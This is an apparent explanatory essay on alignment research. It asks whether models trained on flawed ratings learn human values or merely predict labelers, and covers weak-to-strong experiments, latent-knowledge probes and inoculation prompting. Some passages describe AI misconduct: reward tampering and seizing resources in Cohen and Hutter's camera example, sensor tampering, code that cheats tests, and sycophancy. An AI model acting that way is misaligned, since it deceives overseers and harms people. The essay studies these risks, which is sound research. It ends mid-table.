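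Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that their result was no reason for despair. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a small set of them might be enough. A pretrained language model has probably learned many of them, because its training text is full of remarks such as "she was tired and misread it". The sensible pair may then be easy to specify in the model's own concepts, even if it would be long in a bare programming language. Developers would still have to assume that what people say about their mistakes is a good guide, because it is also behavior. That assumption seems modest. However, "what a labeler would pick" is probably also easy to specify in the same concepts.

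RLHF already makes a normative assumption, and not a very good one. The Bradley-Terry formula treats labelers as people who choose what they want except for random slips. Suppose 80% of labelers choose the crisp but false summary of the rent notice. The formula concludes that the false summary is better by about 1.4 points. If a confident tone also pulls labelers toward a summary, then other conclusions fit equally well:

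| How much better the false summary is | Pull of its confident tone | Labelers who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points | 0 | 80% |
| −1 point | 2.4 points | 80% |
| −3 points | 4.4 points | 80% |

Collecting more labels for the same pair would make the 80% more precise, but it wouldn't show which row is correct. Developers could compare summaries that differ only in tone and subtract the effect of tone, but only if they assume that tone has no value of its own. Few people would object to that assumption for a rent notice, but tone may be a large part of what makes a letter of condolence good.

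The indifferent pair resembles the labeler's predicted judgment, because it reproduces every choice without describing what the labeler was trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that a perfect model of labelers would not by itself reveal human values, and that preferring simpler models would not fix this. The result concerns what an observer can infer from behavior. It doesn't establish which concept a network will learn through gradient descent when it has already been trained on a lot of text about people.

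### Worst cases and ordinary training

Nobody has found a general preference for simple, fast or consistent models that selects the direct translator in every case researchers can imagine. But some of the predictors in ARC's counterexamples are extreme. One is a trillion times the size of the human model, and another tracks every cell of a world in which people can see only totals. The counterexamples don't show that such a preference would fail on a language model trained on human writing, or even that ordinary training would fail without one.

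A method also doesn't have to work in every case to be useful. Christiano and colleagues wrote that if they had to use a powerful AI with little preparation, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. One accurate reporter would then be enough to catch each problem. This fails if every penalty happens to favor the human simulator, as several do in the Game of Life example, and they expected it to break down for very capable models that do their own learning and planning. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano put the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30%. That estimate covers much more than honest reporting, but it suggests that Christiano, who spent years on the worst case, considers it less likely than not.

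## Do models trained on weak labels copy the errors or see past them?

Worst-case arguments don't establish what ordinary training does to a language model, but experiments can help answer that question. To test whether a model has copied its labelers' mistakes, researchers have to know which labels are wrong. They can't know this if the labelers are the best judges available, so they use weaker labelers, usually small AI models, whose mistakes they can identify.

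### A small model as the labeler

In the best-known experiment, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a small model could supervise a much larger one (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

They first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to half of a dataset. This model, the weak supervisor, then labeled the other half, making many mistakes. Next they fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on those labels without marking which ones were wrong. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what the student could have achieved. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

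gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of new questions right, the student gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also get 60% and recover none of the gap.

On most tasks, the experiment therefore separates the right answer from the supervisor's predicted judgment. OpenAI said it hoped the student would follow the supervisor's "underlying intent" even where the labels are flawed. This seems possible because the student is a large model that already knows a lot from pretraining, so the labels may only have to indicate which task to do.

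| Task | What counts as correct | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | the dataset's own answer | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | the best move | near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | passing labels up a chain of medium-sized models |
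| ChatGPT preference data | the human labeler's choice | about 10%, almost never over 20% | extra training on the answers, without their ratings |

Student models outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, so training on flawed labels doesn't simply reproduce the flaws. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found the same in similar experiments on every dataset except four, where all the models scored nearly perfectly.

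The result was weakest on preference data, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They didn't know why this task was harder, but the student recovered 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap if it first learned to predict the text of the answers, both good and bad. This may have made the relevant concept easier for the student to find, which is much like what Wentworth's hope depends on.

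In the preference task, the small model stands in for a bad labeler and the human for a good one. The "correct" answers are the human labelers' choices, so a perfect student would have learned those labelers' judgment, including their mistakes. Even full recovery on this task wouldn't show that a model had learned human values.

### How much do students copy?

Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that the rate of agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 70% of the time, the student must be repeating a wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions.

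Copying also grew during training. On preference data, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of its first pass through the training examples. This resembles the window that Wentworth described, in which a model learns the task from a few labels and then, with more labels, learns the labeler's habits. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on preference data and 15 on the language tasks. But Burns and colleagues could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which developers wouldn't have for a task that nobody can judge.

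Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Alex Turner cited this trend against Yudkowsky's claim about human raters. He argued that if fitting the labeler's errors were an obvious lethal problem, stronger students shouldn't keep doing better when trained on labels from the same weak supervisor. He still expected labeling mistakes to cause some problems.

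Wentworth read the same charts as support for the objection. He roughly estimated that, on the language tasks, the supervisor was right about 60% of the time. When the supervisor was right, the student agreed about 90% of the time, so uncopied errors made up about 6% of all its answers. When the supervisor was wrong, the student repeated the wrong answer about 70% of the time, which added another 28%. Wentworth therefore attributed 28 of the student's 34 points of error to copying, and he called copying the main obstacle to better performance.

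This overstates the copying, as another participant in the discussion pointed out. Some questions are hard for both models, and the student would have got some of them wrong even with perfect labels. When the two models are about the same size, they make very similar predictions, and copying explains almost none of that similarity.

Comparing the student with a model trained on correct answers gives a fairer estimate of the harm from weak labels. On a subset of the language tasks, models that Burns and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers averaged 82%. If that ceiling applied to Wentworth's example, perfect labels would still leave 18 points of error, so the weak labels would account for about 16 of the student's 34. The student would have recovered 6 of the 22 points between its supervisor and the ceiling, or 27% of the gap, which is close to the 25% that Burns and colleagues report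 for plain fine-tuning with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. So the flawed labels probably caused about half of the student's mistakes in this case, which is a lot of harm but much less than if the student had copied every error.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues found a simple way to reduce copying on the language tasks. They added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers:

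loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the probability that the student gives to "yes", f_w is the supervisor's probability, and f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the first quantity matches the second. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students, so the student learns the task from the supervisor's labels before its own answers count heavily in the loss.

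Suppose the student gives "yes" an 80% chance and the supervisor gives it 30%. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student's estimate down toward 30%. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 82.5%, so the student's estimate rises slightly. If the student had leaned toward "no", the same term would have pushed it further toward "no".

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its training labels. The method helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size. It also used the fact that half the correct answers were "yes", which developers wouldn't normally know.

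The extra term favors whatever answer the student already leans toward, which in these experiments was usually the right one. If a student leaned toward what a human labeler would say, the same term would make it more confident in that answer.

### Mistakes that are easy to predict

The main reason for caution about the results is that human mistakes may be easier for a larger model to copy than a small model's mistakes. A small model makes mistakes because it lacks ability, and a larger model may have no convenient way to predict them. But a language model gets a lot of practice at predicting human mistakes, because it learns from text that people wrote. Burns and colleagues called this difference "imitation saliency" and warned that it might make their results look too good. The difference may shrink as more AI-written text enters the training data and makes AI labelers' mistakes easier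 to predict.

Researchers tested the idea by changing the kind of mistake while keeping the number the same. In one experiment on science questions, they built the student so that it could reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly, and it did hardly better than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student did far better than its labels. On other datasets, they mislabeled the longest questions, an easy pattern to detect, and the students learned these errors much faster than they learned a weak model's ordinary mistakes.

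In the most extreme version, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion after each question, writing "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" depending on the weak label. The student could then predict every label by reading one word.

| Gap recovered on the language tasks | Ordinary weak labels | Weak label written in the question |
|---|---|---|
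| Plain fine-tuning | about 20% | 0.2% |
| With the confidence term | about 80% | 4.6%, varying widely between tasks |

This is strong evidence that students see past mistakes mainly when they are hard to predict. It fits the description-length argument that a labeler's habits matter once a short rule can describe them. Real labelers don't print their answers in the question, so human feedback should fall between the two columns. It is probably closer to the right column for confident falsehoods than for a labeler's occasional misreading.

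Burns and colleagues also worried that their students had probably seen discussions of many of the test questions during pretraining. A superhuman model might hold knowledge that no person has written down, which could be harder to bring out. As a first check, they took image models that had learned from pictures without any labels and trained a student on labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, and so closed about 41% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling. A student can therefore outperform its labeler without having seen the right answers in pretraining, at least at recognizing objects.

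### When theory predicts improvement

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) helps explain why students improve on their labels. The student corrects some of the supervisor's wrong labels, and it extends what it has learned to cases where the supervisor was unsure. Correction happens when a student treats similar cases alike. Suppose a supervisor judges ten nearly identical pairs of summaries and gets one wrong. A student that can't tell the ten apart has to give them all the same answer, and the nine correct labels outweigh the wrong one. If the supervisor gets all ten wrong for the same reason, the student has no correct labels on similar cases to outweigh the errors.

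*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a bound for tasks where the model predicts a quantity or a set of probabilities. Under certain assumptions,

error(student) ≤ error(supervisor) − disagreement(student, supervisor).

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student differs from it by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. Under these assumptions, a student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two differ. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has no guaranteed gain. The same work also warns against training too long on weak labels, which is consistent with the drop in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw.

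The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect stronger students to be safer. In the OpenAI experiments, more ability improved the student's performance on the task more than its predictions of the supervisor. That difference could disappear as ability grows further.

A 2025 proposal would limit the total influence of the weak labels, so that each new label counts for less than the one before and the student never has enough evidence to learn the supervisor's habits. This would in effect keep training inside Wentworth's window, but developers would have to guess where the window ends.

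### Looking for the answer inside the model

A model that repeats its labeler's mistakes may still represent the right answers internally. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. A probe trained with correct labels on the original model was right 72% of the time. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a probe trained with correct labels was right 78% of the time. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy. So fine-tuning on flawed labels made the right answers easier for a probe to extract, although training the probe still required correct labels.

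Collin Burns had already tried to do without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS turns each question into two texts, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "no" texts. Otherwise the probe could succeed just by detecting which word came last. Finally, it looks for a probe whose two probabilities, p⁺ that the "yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "no" text is true, make this loss small:

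loss = [ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe that always answered 50% would avoid that penalty entirely, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
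| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation uses no labeled answers, so a labeler's mistakes can't affect it. But swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't be used to determine which is which. In their tests, Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ten datasets and six models. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on most of the test datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for a bias toward one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and the probe. The gain is modest, but it shows that usable information about the right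 answer can be found in a model's activations without labels.

A second test was closer to the problem of hidden knowledge. The researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to lead the model into answering wrongly too. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model stayed high, at 83.8%. The test separates what the model represents as true from what its context leads it to write, but it can't separate truth from human belief. The datasets contain questions whose answers people already know, so a direct translator and a human simulator would score the same on them.

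### Would a few bits be enough?

Burns argued that this tie might be easy to break. Truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy", as Burns, Ye and colleagues put it. In a 2022 companion essay, Burns suggested that a very capable model might contain only a handful of such truth-like features, including what the model itself takes to be true and what a human would believe. If a search could find all of them, developers would need only a little more information to pick the right one.

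Choosing one concept out of eight takes only three bits of information, and choosing between two takes one. A few trustworthy answers could supply that much if they were to questions for which the concepts imply different answers. Such questions are hard to find because developers need to know something that people in general get wrong.

The CCS loss might itself help in some cases. Suppose the model is sure of an answer and people have no idea. The feature for human belief would give both texts 50%, for a loss of 0.25, while the feature for the model's own view would have a loss near zero. With enough such questions, the search would favor the model's view. But if people are confidently wrong, as in the SmartVault example with the perfect screen, both features have a loss near zero, so the loss favors neither.

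More fundamentally, consistency rules out much less than Burns had hoped. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a dog, a probe can answer p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero, even though the probe has nothing to do with truth.

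A linear probe can't express every such rule, so the proof leaves open what CCS finds in practice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with a prominent distraction in the text. In one, each text also gave the opinion of a character called Alice about the answer, which was right only by chance. The probes tended to predict Alice's opinion. In another, the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to each question, and the probes learned to detect which word had been added. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be knowledge.

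Alice's opinion is the clearest test here of the worry about human simulators, because it separates the truth from what a particular person believes, and CCS found the belief. The experiment closely resembles the one in which Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into the question. Both methods failed once somebody's opinion was easy to read from the text, though only one of them used labels. This doesn't show that CCS usually finds opinions, since in ordinary use nobody states one after every question. But it removes the main reason for thinking that only a few features could pass CCS's test. If the truth has few serious rivals, it will be because few features are prominent enough to find, and that can change with the wording of a prompt.

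*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a partial fix. CCS subtracts one average from all the "yes" texts and another from all the "no" texts, which removes the most obvious difference between them. According to the paper, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Its method sorts the texts into clusters with similar activations, then subtracts the averages within each cluster. This removes the effect of an irrelevant word that splits the texts into two groups. The method isn't meant to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates, a problem Farquhar and colleagues expected to persist for future methods without labels.

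### Models with a truthful side and a mistaken side

Another approach is to train a model to give both correct and incorrect answers, so that researchers know which are which. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly in some contexts and to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on activations from contexts where the model answered truthfully, and applied the probes to activations from the "Bob" contexts.

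In Bob's contexts, the probes mostly reported the right answer, especially when they read the middle layers. They would have been wrong there if they had learned to predict the model's output. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than the ones in the probe's training data. A plausible explanation is that the model works out the correct answer first and changes it into Bob's answer in later layers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites this work among the evidence that linear probes can recover correct answers even when a model's outputs are wrong.

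This is the most encouraging result for the intended concept, since the probes separated the truth from a regular, predictable error. It also comes close to the reporter that the owner of the SmartVault wanted, one that learns from easy cases and stays honest on hard ones. But the probes learned from trustworthy labels, in contexts where the truth and the model's output agreed. Mallen and colleagues had also trained the models to give the correct answer whenever Bob was absent, which regularly required the models to work out the truth. A model trained only on flawed ratings might be less likely to represent the truth in a form that a simple probe can read.

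A related experiment hides a fact instead of a rule. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the model's training data nor its prompt. The researchers recovered it both with methods that only questioned the model and with methods that examined its activations, for instance by converting a middle layer's activations directly into words, as if that layer were the last. They call this a proof of concept. The experiment separates what a model knows from what it says, but a secret word is much easier to check than a judgment, because everyone who sees the word can confirm that it fits the descriptions.

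### Labels that support one another

CCS checks one question at a time. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a whole dataset so that the labels would support one another. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α · Σ log P(each label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

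The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the other questions and their labels. The second part subtracts points for logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels to raise the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished set.

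Training on the labels from this search worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels for checking solutions to math problems and for answering questions that invite common misconceptions. It did better than training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless. The questions about misconceptions matter most here because they separate the truth from what many people believe. Labels based on what people commonly say should also predict one another, yet the search settled on the true answers.

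The method can only bring out a concept that is already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. Without labels, the model had no information about this preference, and the method did no better than chance. The method also worked poorly on long inputs, because the model has to process many labeled examples at once.

That limit matters for human values. If a pretrained model has a natural concept of what is good for people, a search for coherent labels might find it without learning a labeler's habits. But the search will find what people usually approve of if that is the model's most natural concept. Coherence can't show which concept the search has found, since a set of popular moral opinions can be as easy to predict as a set of correct ones. Researchers can compare labels on factual questions with known answers, but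 they would usually have to compare labels on values with somebody's judgment.

### Turning activations into text

A probe tests for one property at a time, which researchers have to choose in advance. *Split Personality Training* describes two newer projects, LatentQA (2024) and Activation Oracles (2026), that train a separate decoder to translate a model's activations into ordinary language. A user could ask such a decoder what the model is trying to do, or whether the model considers its last answer true.

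*Split Personality Training* gives a model a second personality, trained to reveal what the first one leaves out. The hope is that the second personality can draw directly on everything the model has computed. Some earlier work supports this, since it found that models explain their own computations better than other models do.

The decoder and the second personality are both reporters in the sense used in work on eliciting latent knowledge. If their training answers come from cases that people can check, a decoder that describes what is in the activations again scores the same as one that describes what a person would expect to find there, so training could produce either. Tests with planted facts, such as Bob's errors or the secret word, can catch the second kind of decoder when the planted fact is surprising. They are less useful for knowledge that researchers didn't plant and wouldn't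 recognize.

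## Can better data or well-chosen questions separate the rival concepts?

In the weak-to-strong experiments, student models mostly copied the mistakes that were easy to predict, so removing such mistakes from the labels should help. But even perfect labels cannot distinguish between concepts that agree on every training case. Developers also need cases where labels based on human values would differ from labels based on the rival concepts.

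### Cleaning up the labels

In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues proposed several remedies, the first of which is a more forgiving loss that doesn't penalize harmless differences in wording. Developers generate a second answer for comparison, and the reporter's answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the second, and 0 otherwise. This removes the reward for copying a labeler's arbitrary choices, but it also fails to penalize vague answers. For example, if the diamond turns out to be safe, an answer that gave this a 10% chance isn't unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%. Christiano and colleagues would avoid this problem by having the reporter describe many definite outcomes sampled from the predictor, and counting how often the diamond is safe.

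A forgiving loss doesn't help when the labeler is confident and wrong, like the one who picked the crisp but false summary of the rent notice. Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a judgment might be mistaken. A critic could direct the labeler to the sentence about existing tenants. If the labeler then feels unsure, developers can drop the pair, as long as enough confident judgments remain. Christiano and colleagues expect such criticism to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict what will happen, what is true and what people will conclude. The critic does have to report what it has learned, and getting it to do so is close to the problem that eliciting latent knowledge is meant to solve. But a person can often check a doubt they would never have thought of, and a false alarm loses only one label.

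Another remedy is to learn from fewer examples. If an honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples, training can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. At exactly 1 in 10,000, the set has about a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with about 1% at 1 in a million. If training needs a billion examples, even an error rate of one in a billion produces one mistake on average. However, learning from fewer examples could favor the human simulator, because a reporter could learn quickly by reusing the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that an honest reporter may need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where translation is complicated.

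Checking a billion labels with extreme care would be very expensive, so developers would concentrate on the few that matter most. If they have some scenes outside the training set where the honest reporter and the human simulator disagree, they can use methods such as influence functions to estimate how much each training example affects the model's answers in those scenes. They could then discard the most influential examples or relabel them more carefully.

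Throwing out doubtful pairs could work well when labelers' mistakes are rare. But if labelers choose the confident falsehood in 200 of 10,000 pairs, no single label makes much difference, and none looks like an outlier. Discarding pairs also tends to remove the cases on which the rival concepts disagree, leaving data that fit both equally well. Relabeling is better, because a corrected label on a pair that fooled the original labeler is direct evidence against the concept "whatever a hurried labeler would pick".

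### Asking which concept was meant

In an old machine learning fable, a neural network was trained to spot tanks hidden in a forest. All the photos with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the photos without them on cloudy days, so the network learned only to recognize sunshine. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses the story to show that a person, unlike the network, could notice that the labels fit both "tank" and "sunny" and ask which one the developer meant.

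The usual way of choosing which examples to label is to pick borderline cases. A network that has learned to detect sunshine rather than tanks would select pictures of middling brightness. The user, seeing no tanks, would keep saying no, and the network would learn to accept only very bright pictures. This process would never test whether tanks matter, because it only locates the boundary of the one concept the network has learned. Arbital suggests instead blocking that concept, to see whether the network can learn a different one from the same labels.

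A commenter on the article thought that a moderately capable AI could work out what people would say about the two readings, so the real difficulty was motivating it to ask. Another replied that developers can't assume this if the AI is still learning what a "user" is or what a user wants. The first commenter seems closer to the truth for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about people and what they want. But choosing the right question could still be hard, because ratings of summaries leave countless questions open, such as whether a summary's quality depends on the day of the week, and only a few are worth asking.

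One good question can be as informative as many ratings. If a model asked labelers whether they valued a confident tone for itself or took it as a sign of accuracy, most would presumably say the latter. That answer would be relevant to every comparison in which they had preferred a confident falsehood.

### Why trying it out gives the wrong answer

The form of the question also matters. In the strawberry example, a person shown a convincing plastic fake still presses the button, so a real trial always favors the concept further down the causal chain. Arbital explains that the experiment interferes with the channel that was supposed to carry information about what people meant. The AI correctly learns what causes button presses, but the person doesn't know the strawberry is fake and so doesn't object to it.

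Arbital's alternative is for the AI to put the possible concepts into words, or to describe a hypothetical case in enough detail, and from enough angles, for people to see what is going on. The two methods can give opposite answers about the same pair of summaries:

| How the model asks | What the labeler picks | What the answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shows both summaries without comment | the crisp, false one | predicted labeler judgment |
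| Explains which summary is false, and why, then asks which is better | the accurate one | human values or informed approval |

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a parallel argument in 2022 about agents that test what their reward depends on. In Cohen and Hutter's retelling for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera, receives it as reward, and chooses actions to make that reward as high as possible. All of its past rewards fit two theories equally well: reward depends on the number the box displays, or on the number the camera records.

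An advanced agent has a reason to test which theory is right, if it can do so without risking much reward. It can hold up to the camera a piece of paper with a different number from the one on the box. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the theory that the reward depends on the box's number. From then on, the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. More energy can always reduce the risk of something damaging the camera, so Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and to win if it is powerful enough.

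Their conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the agent plans rationally over the long term and has no strong built-in beliefs about where its reward comes from. It also assumes that the agent is trying to get reward, which Alex Turner disputes. An agent that cared about the state of the world, and treated the number only as evidence about it, would learn nothing useful from the piece of paper, because it would know that it had made the camera unreliable. So the argument is strong for an agent that already seeks reward, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

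Describing cases in words requires someone who knows the truth about them. Developers know it for a false summary they wrote themselves, but for a plan that only the AI understands, they would have to trust the AI's own account. If that account were slanted, it could mislead the people answering. Even a well-informed answer is still something a person says, so a model could learn to predict what people say after someone explains the case to them. That would be a large improvement on predicting a hurried labeler, but it wouldn't separate informed approval from human values.

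### Keeping several hypotheses alive

Ordinary training produces one model, even when very different models would fit the labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the danger with a set of chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it, so a network could learn to detect the drain and then miss the collapsed lung in untreated patients.

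Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. Every head has to fit the labeled examples. The heads also see unlabeled examples from the situations in which people will use the network, and training pushes their predictions there to be unrelated:

loss = Σ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σ R(fᵢ)

CE is the error of head fᵢ on the labeled data. MI is mutual information, which is zero when two heads' predictions are statistically independent. R penalizes a head for giving nearly every example the same label, and the λs are the weights. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answers while relying on the same feature.

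Next, a person labels the few examples on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right. If the labeled photos show only cows on grass and camels on sand, one head might learn the animals and another the backgrounds. Their answers on a single photo of a cow in the desert would show which head learned the animals.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photos of birds. In the labeled set, every waterbird was in front of water and every land bird in front of land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background:

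| Method, with two candidate models | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same two, choosing between them with extra labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The middle row shows that good questions help little if no candidate has learned the right concept. The two separately trained networks had probably both learned the background. Once DivDis had found distinct candidates, it needed only four new labels to outperform two other methods that used 128. This supports Collin Burns's hope that a few trustworthy answers could identify the right concept from a short list.

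Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the result about irrational agents, has worked with colleagues on a related idea called concept extrapolation. An AI looks for different ways its goal could extend to situations that training didn't cover. It can then ask people which one they meant or, if it can't ask, act cautiously by choosing something acceptable under all of them. For the rent notice, the cautious choice would be a summary that is both crisp and true. Caution is less useful when every available option is bad under at least one interpretation of the goal.

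The main limit on these methods is that someone must be able to label the decisive cases correctly. Anyone can recognize a cow in the desert, but human values and the labeler's predicted judgment differ on exactly the cases that labelers get wrong. If one head prefers true summaries and another prefers confident ones, the most informative pairs will contain a clumsy but true summary and a confident but false one. A hurried labeler will choose the false summary in most of these pairs, and the developer will keep the wrong head. Needing only a few labels makes it more practical for an expert to spend a day on each, which helps with rent notices and perhaps with some research, but not with cases that no expert can judge.

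Lee and colleagues also describe a way to choose between concepts without new labels. They trained two heads on pictures that each joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a vehicle, then used a tool that highlights the parts of a picture a network relies on. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A developer who wanted a vehicle detector could therefore choose the right head by checking the highlights on one training picture, even though both heads gave that picture the same label. A similar check on a reward model might show whether it relies on a summary's tone or on its agreement with the source. But identifying a concept such as "what is good for tenants" in a network is much harder than seeing which half of a picture it uses.

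### Changing the instructions to fit the ratings

If developers can't correct a flawed signal, they can change the task to match it. Two groups independently published this idea in October 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, and afterwards they leave the instruction out.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model afterwards answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. For example, if the instruction raised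 the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 95%, the number of bits needed to encode that choice would fall from 6.6 to less than 0.1, leaving very little for training to improve.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to flawed training data. In one experiment, the user always proposed a correct answer to a math problem, and the training replies praised the user before working through the problem. These data fit both "agree when the user is right" and "always agree", and ordinary training on them made a small model more likely to accept wrong answers. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency, usually with a small loss in math performance. In another experiment, every training solution was code that cheated by working only on the visible test. With two of the four instructions tested,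 the model wrote correct code more often after training than before.

The training prompt for the rent notice might ask for the summary a hurried reader would prefer, accurate or not. The labeler's choice would then be a correct answer to the prompt, and the model would be less likely to learn that false summaries are good in general.

The method has some practical weaknesses. The wording can matter a great deal. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested, but developers can use this to choose instructions only if they can measure the behavior. Wichers and colleagues also point out that developers have to know about the behavior in advance.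 The method therefore can't address a habit that nobody has noticed, though it is less demanding than correcting the labels, since one sentence about confident tone could cover thousands of pairs.

A broader instruction might cover habits that developers don't know about. Tan and colleagues found that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three different datasets. By analogy, developers could tell a model during training to give whatever answer this rater would choose. Wichers and colleagues tried something similar for code, telling the model that only passing the test counted, but neither group tried it with ordinary human ratings. Telling the model to give the rater's preferred answer would also give it a lot of practice at predicting raters.

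That practice could matter later, because inoculation may hide a behavior without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The inoculated versions were also trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction failed in one of ten training runs, and the researchers left that run out of later comparisons.

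| Model and prompt | Says its name is Hitler | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
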